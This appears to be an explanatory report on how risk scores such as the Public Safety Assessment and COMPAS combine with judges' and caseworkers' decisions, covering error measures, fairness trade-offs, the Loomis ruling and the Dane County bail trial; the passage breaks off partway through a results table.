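# Risk scores and human judgement in courts and welfare agencies: joint decisions, failures and public trust

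## How a risk score and a human judgement become one decision

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, such as missing a court date or coming to harm at home. Courts use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail, child protection offices to help choose which reports of neglect to investigate, and welfare agencies to help find wrongly paid benefits. A judge or caseworker usually has the last word, so the outcome is a joint decision, shaped by both an algorithm's output and a human's judgement. Supporters expect the algorithm and the human to correct each other's mistakes. Whether they do is an empirical question, as is the effect on public trust when they do not.

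*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, found that most of them rest on conventional statistics. A typical tool adds up points for a few facts, such as age and earlier convictions, using weights that researchers estimated from past cases. The reviewers could identify only one court or parole system that had used advanced machine learning for this purpose, the parole board in Pennsylvania.

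### One bail case from record to outcome

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool developed by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures. It estimates how likely a released defendant is to miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that researchers built it from about 750,000 cases and that four states use it statewide.

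Suppose police arrest a man of 30 for theft. He has one earlier conviction, and last year he missed a hearing because he was in hospital. Court staff look up his records and fill in nine factors. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists four that feed the score for missing court: a pending charge, a prior conviction, missed hearings in the past two years, and older missed hearings. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows only administrative data, so the missed hearing counts even if the man explains that he was in hospital. It would also count if nobody could show that he had received the summons, but not if he had been in jail that day. Staff can still tell the judge about the hospital stay.

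Defining the outcome to be predicted already involves value choices. The PSA predicts arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported and that recorded offending varies with local police resources. A court that uses the chance of arrest to measure danger accepts arrests as a good enough stand-in despite these problems, perhaps without noticing.

The PSA then converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. It doesn't include a recommendation, so local officials write the rules that turn scores into a proposed action. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how. A team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police draws up a grid and chooses a presumed level of release for each pair of scores. The lowest level adds no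 conditions, while higher levels may bring regular check-ins or electronic monitoring.

The team has to fill in the grid before it knows how people with each score behave locally. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, people with the lowest score on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time, but a county that adopts the tool can't know its own rate until it has collected data. Even then, the team would have to decide how much monitoring a one-in-ten chance of failure justifies, which data alone can't determine. Many teams also place people charged with serious violence at a higher level regardless of their scores. Applying the thresholds and policy rules to the scores produces a recommendation, which is the action proposed to the judge.

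A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, not whether intervening would help, and the grid that links scores to actions can hide this. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups: those who would avoid rearrest with or without cash bail, those who would be rearrested either way, those who would be rearrested only without bail, and those who would be rearrested only with it. Two people with the same score can belong to different groups. According to APPR's guide, simple reminders improve court appearance by roughly 30 to 50 percent, while there is no sound evidence that bail money paid up front improves it. A text reminder may therefore be a better response than jail to a high score for missing court.

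The judge now decides, and may know about the hospital, the man's job and housing, the strength of the evidence and both lawyers' arguments. Relevant facts that the human has and the algorithm's data lack are called private information, and they are the main reason to expect a human to add anything. If the judge releases the man, the court learns some weeks or months later whether he returned for his hearing, but if the judge jails him, it never learns whether he would have returned.

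### Four ways of combining the two

In the bail case, the score is advice. The judge reads it alongside other material and must make his or her own decision.

A score can also set a **default**, an action that takes effect unless a human changes it. A decision that departs from a recommendation or default is an override. The PSA becomes more like a default when a county adopts a grid with presumed release levels, and APPR advises counties to limit overrides, since otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule". Whether a proposal is advice or a default depends partly on how much harder it is to reject than to accept. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, it works as a default even if the manual calls it advice.

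In other agencies the score is a **filter** that determines whom humans examine. A benefits office might rank 10,000 claims and pass the top 500 to its investigators. The investigators can clear people whom the model flagged wrongly, but they never open the other 9,500 files, so they cannot find cases the model missed.

Finally, a system may **act with no human check**. It stops a payment or issues a demand, and an official looks at the case only if the recipient complains. The recipient therefore has to find any errors, but may not know what data the system used.

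An organisation chart does not always show which form is in use. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the concern that officials "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case. For the cases ahead, human oversight means that a person has both the ability and the duty to understand, correct or stop the output, and a signature at the end of the process is weak evidence of either.

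### Measuring a score's mistakes

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss court if released. A tool flags 200 people as high risk, and 120 of the flags are right. The other 80 are false positives, people the tool flagged who would have turned up. Another 80 are false negatives, people the tool did not flag who would miss court, so the tool makes 160 errors in total.

It also makes the tool 84% accurate, which sounds respectable until one notices that flagging nobody would be 80% accurate. Accuracy is a poor guide whenever the bad outcome is uncommon, and it conceals how the errors divide. That division depends on the threshold, the level of risk at which a person counts as high risk. A lower threshold catches more of the people who would miss court and flags more of those who would not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical, and a short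 formula, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, set out for a hiring decision, shows why. In terms of flags, the errors cost least overall if one flags a person whenever

risk ≥ cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

If a court regards a missed hearing and a needless restriction as equally bad, the threshold for restricting a defendant is a 50% risk of a missed hearing. If it regards a missed hearing as four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. The data can be used to estimate the risk, but not to decide how bad each error is.

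A risk score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated risk matches the share of people who go on to have the outcome. For example, about one in ten defendants given a 10% risk should go on to fail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. Most report the area under the curve, or AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people across all possible thresholds. As R Street's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* explains, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen defendant who failed before trial than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

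In *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73, which they describe as typically "good to excellent". For pairs like those above, this means the tools ranked the wrong person as higher risk, or failed to separate the two, roughly three times in ten. The invented tool with 160 errors is better than this, because its AUC must be at least 0.75 if higher scores on it always mean higher risk.

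A good AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated tool would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but the stated risks would be far too low. Neither AUC nor calibration is enough to establish that a tool is fair between groups, because several reasonable measures of fairness cannot all hold at once when groups have different rates of the predicted outcome. The dispute over the American tool COMPAS made this conflict famous.

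All these measures depend on outcomes that often can't be observed. A defendant in jail cannot miss court, so the records cover outcomes only for people whom a judge released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the selective labels problem, and finds it wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. For example, a welfare agency that investigates only flagged claims learns little about fraud among the rest. If the invented court jailed all 200 flagged people, nobody could count the 80 false positives.

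If judges jail people partly on private information, released defendants are an unreliable guide to how jailed defendants with the same record would have behaved, because the two groups differ in ways the record does not show. Researchers have found partial ways round this. Some compare strict and lenient judges who receive cases at random. Imai and colleagues instead obtained everything that judges in a Utah trial had in front of them, including the arresting officers' statements, so that little could remain hidden from the researchers.

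### What an override has to achieve

A judge could override the tool in the example of the 1,000 defendants, but the table counts a flag as the decision and gives both types of error equal weight.

| Decision | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the tool throughout | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Lift 50 flags at random | about 60 | about 110 | about 170 |
| Lift 50 flags, of which 40 were wrong | 40 | 90 | 130 |
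| Add 50 flags at random | about 125 | about 75 | about 200 |

The tool's flags are correct 60% of the time. Overriding 50 of them at random would therefore correct about 20 errors and introduce about 30, a net increase of ten. If a judge instead picks out 50 flagged people of whom 40 would have come to court, overriding those flags corrects 40 errors and introduces ten. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overridden flags were wrong. The judge therefore needs to know which flags to distrust, but does not need to forecast better than the tool across the whole caseload.

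Harsher overrides, in which the judge flags people the score did not, are harder to get right. Only 80 of the 800 unflagged people, or one in ten, would miss court, and again more than half of the judge's additions need to be right. To pick them that accurately, the judge needs strong information that the score lacks.

The result depends on how much harm is assigned to each kind of error. If a false positive counts double, because an unnecessary night in jail seems worse than a missed hearing, following the tool produces 240 units of harm and lifting 50 flags at random produces about 230. Random overrides then appear to help, but only because the threshold was too low for those weights; flagging nobody would produce 200 units. It is worth checking whether the threshold fitted the court's values before crediting or blaming a judge for overrides.

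McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation system into the result if everyone followed its recommendations and the gain or loss when people depart from them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should count against it, is one way the second part can go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this bias leads people to overlook problems a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

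Judges seem to behave differently, at least so far. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides in the court studies and no sign of general over-reliance. In Utah, the PSA recommended release without bail in about 64% of the cases where judges saw it, and judges still set cash bail in roughly seven out of ten of those. These findings are a reason not to assume automation bias wherever people use risk scores, but they don't show that the overrides were good decisions.

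A subtler mistake can arise when the human and the algorithm rely on the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat a recommendation as independent of their own information when the two overlap. A judge who forms a bad impression from a long criminal record, then takes a high score based on that record as confirmation, has counted the record twice. The PSA carries this risk, since APPR says it uses the same information that judges normally consider. In the model, assistance is more likely to help when the overlap is small.

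### Three questions that need separate answers

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organise the research around three questions. Does the tool predict the outcome (predictive validity)? Does it predict better than an unaided human (machine against human)? Do decisions improve when a human receives its output (machine plus human)? People often cite an answer to one question as though it also answered the others.

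A valid tool may still not be worth having. An AUC of 0.70 means that the tool ranks people better than chance, but judges also do better than chance, and may do as well as the tool or better.

An algorithm can outperform judges without improving the decisions they make with its help. The best-known comparison is a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss. A machine-learning model trained on bail cases could in theory have cut pretrial failures, mainly missed hearings, by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. These estimates assume that courts follow the model. A judge who ignores it gets none of the gain, and one who overrides it in the wrong cases may do harm. The simulation also did not test the simple point systems that most courts use. In a randomised bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the PSA's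 recommendations on their own produced more false positives than the judges did, and giving judges the score made no significant difference to their errors.

The reverse inference also fails. A trial that randomly gives some judges a score and withholds it from others directly tests judges' decisions made with the score, but it includes no cases that the algorithm decided alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) explains that researchers can then only place bounds on the difference between algorithm and human unless they add further assumptions.

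Evidence from outside the courts suggests that people working with AI often do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combination outperformed humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the human or the AI by 0.35. Generative AI is very different from a nine-factor points table, and the analysis excluded simple predictive models. The same researchers' 2024 analysis is more relevant because it covered mostly older systems. It found the same pattern, with a gain of 0.64 over humans alone and a shortfall of 0.23 against the better performer. Results varied so widely between experiments that neither average can predict the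 result in a particular courthouse.

This shortfall can be avoided. McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions with different recommendation algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it selectively, when they were unsure. With its help, they did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. However, the task was hypothetical, and the researchers could score the outcome, which is rarely possible in a bail court.

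Even a well-run trial may not settle whether people make better decisions with a risk score, because the answer depends on how much harm one assigns to each outcome. In Utah, judges with the PSA were somewhat more lenient than judges without it. Imai and colleagues found that the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions made with the score are better. Other assumptions can change the ranking or leave it uncertain.

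### Trust in the tool and trust in the agency

"Trust" can mean at least two things here. Trust in a tool is the willingness to rely on its output, and it shows in behaviour, such as how often a caseworker changes a decision after reading a score. Institutional trust is people's confidence that a public body acts competently and fairly, which researchers usually measure by survey. Either can change without the other. A resident may trust the county court without having heard of the PSA, while a judge in that court has a low opinion of the score and usually sets it aside. Someone else may distrust algorithms but accept the court's use of one because a judge makes the decision. That person's trust depends on how much they believe the judge really contributes to the decision.

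Opinion surveys cannot show whether either kind of trust is deserved. For a tool, the relevant evidence is its error rates, its calibration among the people to whom the agency applies it, and its results in tests under working conditions. Some users respond to such evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States military academy with members of the public. When deciding whether to change a judgement, the cadets responded more to signs of justified confidence, such as testing and error rates, than to whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets' training may explain this, and the task was military, so caseworkers with heavy caseloads might well behave differently.

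An agency also earns trust in other ways, most importantly by finding and correcting its mistakes. APPR tells courts to give the individual scores to the defendant and both lawyers, and to compare predicted with actual outcomes once the tool is in use. The man who missed a hearing because he was in hospital can ask the judge to discount the absence only if he learns that it raised his score. If a court keeps this information from defendants and surveys still show high confidence in the court, that confidence is misplaced, and it would be sensible for people to trust the court less once they found out.

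## COMPAS: unequal error rates, a court's warnings and laboratory tests

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment that the American company equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells to criminal justice agencies. It dates from 1998 and, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), had been used to assess over one million people by then.

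The PSA uses nine facts from court records, whereas COMPAS also draws on an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* counts 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software turns the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10, which it labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). A separate part of the COMPAS report covers needs such as housing and drug treatment. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that most of the 137 items belong to that part and are not used in the risk score. The company treats the weights used in the score as a trade secret.

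Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders, but courts also used its scores as advice in other decisions. Broward County in Florida used them mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012, and judges received the scores as an attachment to the report they read before sentencing.

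### ProPublica's figures and the vendor's reply

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 records, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. To compare errors, they took the 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up and treated a medium or high score as flagging a risk of reoffending.

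| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants, and had done so for almost half of them. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold for a flag was too low. When the reporters counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a threefold difference.

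Northpointe reanalysed the data and, in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejected the charge of racial bias. It relied on the last row of the table, which shows that roughly six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged reoffended, whether they were black or white, so a judge could read a flag the same way for both. Other critics similarly pointed out that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

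ProPublica and Northpointe calculated different shares from the same counts. ProPublica calculated the share of people who had not reoffended who had been flagged, while Northpointe calculated the share of flagged people who reoffended.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates. The proof needs four quantities, each measured within one group:

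- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags and wrong flags make up the rest, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, TPR × pN × (1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1−p)N, gives the false positive rate:

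FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Suppose that PPV and TPR are both 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of flags are correct, the tool must flag 500 people in total, including 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 0.40. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, the tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, so the false positive rate is about 0.17. People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

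The Broward figures fit the formula. The term p/(1−p) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which by itself makes the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. COMPAS also caught a larger share of black reoffenders, 72% against 52%, which multiplies the ratio by another 1.4. The slightly higher PPV for black defendants reduces it by about 15%, giving the ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica reported. Some gap was unavoidable if flags were to be equally reliable, but the formula doesn't show that the gap had to be this large.

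The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, and neither is likely in a criminal court. A county could raise the threshold for black defendants until the false positive rates matched. A flag would then mean a higher risk for a black defendant than for a white one, and two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race.

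Which fairness measure should take priority depends largely on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives flagged people a harsher penalty. The average difference in punishment between two groups is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. If a flag in Broward had meant 30 more days in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would have served about 6.4 days more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. It's hard to see how equally reliable flags would make up for that. If a flag brought an offer of drug treatment or job training, the same gap would be less troubling, and the people the tool missed might have more reason to complain. Amsterdam later faced the same choice between fairness measures with a welfare model.

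Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, policing accounts for some of the difference in base rates and some of the flags' apparent reliability. Calculating different rates from the same data cannot correct for this.

COMPAS did less well on gender by Northpointe's own standard. ProPublica found that 61% of high-scoring men reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of high-scoring women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

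### A secret formula in a Wisconsin sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing showed high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited them at sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

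Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because its formula was secret and he could not check the accuracy of his score. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him as an individual, and that it took his gender into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On secrecy, it noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record that he could check, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and that the judge had seen no more than he had. This only partly meets the objection, because checking the answers can reveal a wrong number of arrests but not a badly chosen weight. On group data, the court said that a sentence based mainly on the score might be unlawful, but that judges could weigh it with other evidence. It noted that the corrections department expected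 its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases. On gender, the court reasoned that a tool that ignored the different reoffending rates of men and women would misclassify both, which is roughly what had happened to women in Broward.

The ruling allows a judge to consider a COMPAS score but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

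Such a rule is hard to enforce. A judge who has seen a score can only guess what he or she would have done without it, and an appeal court has little evidence beyond the judge's word. The judge's independent reasons may also overlap with the score. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, so a judge who also cites a long record may be counting it twice.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to state these limits and to carry written warnings:

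- The company has kept the weights and the method of calculation secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
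- The developer intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also thought that her court had not understood COMPAS. The lawyers had been unable to answer many of the court's questions about how the tool worked, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe, although, she wrote, "The court needed all the help it could get." By contrast, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by the vendor equivant, presents the ruling as an endorsement of COMPAS in sentencing.

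There seems to be no study comparing Wisconsin sentences with and without the warnings, so any evidence on whether they work is indirect, and what exists is discouraging. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a risk score to people who were predicting the outcomes of bail and loan cases. Almost all of them made the predictions more accurate, but none got people to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not. Green and Chen also cite earlier work in which people relied on algorithms even when these were described as having low accuracy. The Wisconsin warnings also contain no numbers, so a judge who reads that studies have questioned the ratings of minority offenders still doesn't know whether to treat a black defendant's score of 8 as a 7 or as a 4.

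### Tests with people who are not judges

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS's predictions with those of members of the public. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which listed sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and the number of prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

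The vendor objected that the researchers had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had not tested their own model on an independent sample. The first objection seems fair, but it does little to help the company's case, because two facts that a court clerk can look up appear to predict nearly as well as COMPAS, however many inputs it uses.

The finding about people was less robust. Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether they had been right, so they could learn as they went along. Judges get no such immediate feedback. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and four sets of cases, and gave feedback to only some participants, chosen at random. Two of the sets came from Broward:

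| Outcome to predict | Share with that outcome | COMPAS correct | People correct, with feedback | People correct, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 65% | 64% | 62% |
| New arrest for violence | 11% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

The original result held for arrests of any kind. For violence, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they predicted it much too often, even though the instructions repeatedly gave them the true rate. COMPAS's 89% accuracy is not impressive in itself, since predicting that nobody would be violent would be just as accurate.

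How well people and tools rank defendants is more informative. In one set of cases from a south-western state, 9% of the people went back to prison. Participants given detailed descriptions and no feedback placed 58% of the eventual reoffenders in the riskier half of the list, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The LSI-R, a widely used tool, placed 74% there. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. Still, courtroom conditions differ from those in which people kept up with the algorithm, where they saw a few relevant facts and learned immediately whether each guess was right.

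These experiments compared people's predictions with a score's, whereas in court a person is given the score. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, studied how machine advice affects people's predictions about defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. Some of the unchanged predictions may already have matched the advice, so this figure alone doesn't show how often participants rejected it.

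Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a much larger influence. They built their own bail score, about as accurate as those in use, and asked 554 people to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants, and about half the participants, chosen at random, saw the score. Green and Chen rated the accuracy of each estimate from 0 to 1, a scale on which answering "50%" every time earns 0.75. People without the score averaged 0.756, barely better than that. People with it averaged 0.786, but most would have done better to copy the score, which averaged 0.807 on its own. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the score alone.

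Participants in the laboratory tests could not tell when to depart from the score. Their opinions of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they tended to do. They had a fair idea of how much the score had influenced them, which gives some support to trial judges who claim to know this about themselves.

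The score also changed estimates of risk unevenly. On average, it moved participants' estimates about 61% of the way from their unaided estimate to the score. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, it moved them 68% of the way for black defendants and 54% for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% about white defendants. Race did not explain these departures once the researchers took other characteristics into account. Participants added risk for earlier convictions and missed hearings, which the score had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants. People using a score can therefore produce a racial gap that validating the score alone would not reveal.

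It is uncertain how far these findings apply to judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out that online participants do not represent experts, and that they make predictions, not decisions. Nobody goes to jail because of their answers, and nobody blames them if a released defendant commits a murder. The descriptions also leave out most of the private information that judges have, so participants can do little to improve on the score, but they spare participants the irrelevant material that judges have to sift, such as a defendant's manner in court. The experiments are better for identifying possible mistakes than for measuring how often judges make them. One of those mistakes may also occur in real courts. Green and Chen cite research that found Broward judges penalising black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher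 COMPAS risk category.

### COMPAS ten years after the dispute

Researchers in 2026 still treat COMPAS as a leading risk tool, though a current count of the courts that use it is hard to find. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi name it and the PSA as the two prominent American tools. They note that equivant still publishes little about how COMPAS works, and that attempts to reconstruct its formula suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. Much of the debate about artificial intelligence in court has therefore been about a tool that is probably much simpler than that term suggests. Its accuracy is also ordinary. In ProPublica's data, the 1-to-10 scores ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 66% of the time (an AUC of about 0.66), and large studies of sentencing tools have found AUC values between 0.57 and 0.75.

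The dispute has influenced research more than it has influenced how tools are checked. *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article on regulation, describes COMPAS as the most criticised risk tool and uses ProPublica's findings to introduce the competing definitions of fairness. Validation studies still mostly use the vendor's definition. The 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of its 11 studies reported weaker results for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi caution that this conclusion rests on predictive parity, the equal reliability of flags, and that comparing error rates might have led to a different one. A county can therefore buy a tool with published evidence that it is fair to black defendants without knowing how often it wrongly flags them.

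## Dane County, Wisconsin: bail hearings with and without a score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk score in real bail hearings, showing it to the official who made the decision in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the study as the first randomised trial of how such a score affects judges' decisions in criminal courts. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county, which has about 540,000 residents and includes the state capital, Madison.

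The county wanted a risk tool partly because of racial disparities. The trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), cites campaigners' figures that black people made up 48% of those in jail but only 5 to 6% of residents. Officials chose the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), but they were wary of mixed or unfair results and wanted to test the tool locally, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

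### The assessment and the hearing

The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history to produce a violence flag and two six-point scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It doesn't use race or gender and requires no interview. Dane County's rules, the Decision Making Framework, then recommend either a signature bond or cash bail, along with a level of supervision.

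A defendant with a signature bond pays nothing up front. He owes the sum named in the bond if he misses court or breaks a condition, though the county rarely collected it. A defendant with cash bail must deposit the money before he can leave jail. Under Wisconsin law, the amount could be no more than was needed to ensure he returned to court, so the risk of a missed hearing mattered more to the bail decision than the risk of a new crime.

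A court commissioner, a judicial officer who handles first hearings, saw 20 to 40 defendants in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. He had the arresting officer's sworn statement and heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, who might mention the defendant's job, family or years in the county. The PSA uses none of these local ties. In one hearing that PBS Wisconsin reported, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond.

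Commissioner Jason Hanson heard the vast majority of the cases in the trial. He told the researchers that he looked first at the score for missing court and the past missed hearings behind it, then at whether the defendant had a pending case, and then at the new-crime score. He paid little attention to the violence flag and was sceptical of the recommendation, which he suspected was based more on a local debate about community standards than on evidence. He still called the PSA "the best tool I have". When asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or jail time.

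### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them, while the software would not print one for odd-numbered cases. Nobody could steer a defendant into either group, and everyone in the courtroom could tell whether there should be a printout. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up for each case.

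In the even-numbered cases, the commissioner therefore received both a score and information from a record search, such as pending cases that the prosecutor did not always know about. Any benefit from the trial could have come from the better record search rather than the scores.

### Comparing errors that nobody can count

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as a false negative if the person is then arrested again, and cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have been arrested on a signature bond. The court's records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because of selective labels, a problem that randomisation offers a way to address.

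Let G be the share of defendants who would avoid arrest if they all received signature bonds. Some of them do receive one, and the researchers can see that they stay out of trouble. The rest receive cash bail needlessly. So in each group of cases:

false positives = G − signature bonds with no new arrest

Nobody knows G. But the case numbers divided defendants at random, so G should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. When the researchers subtract one group's false positives from the other's, G cancels out:

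change in false positives = −(change in signature bonds with no new arrest)

Imai and colleagues reported 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it in the first year of the trial.

| Share of all cases | Without PSA | With PSA | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
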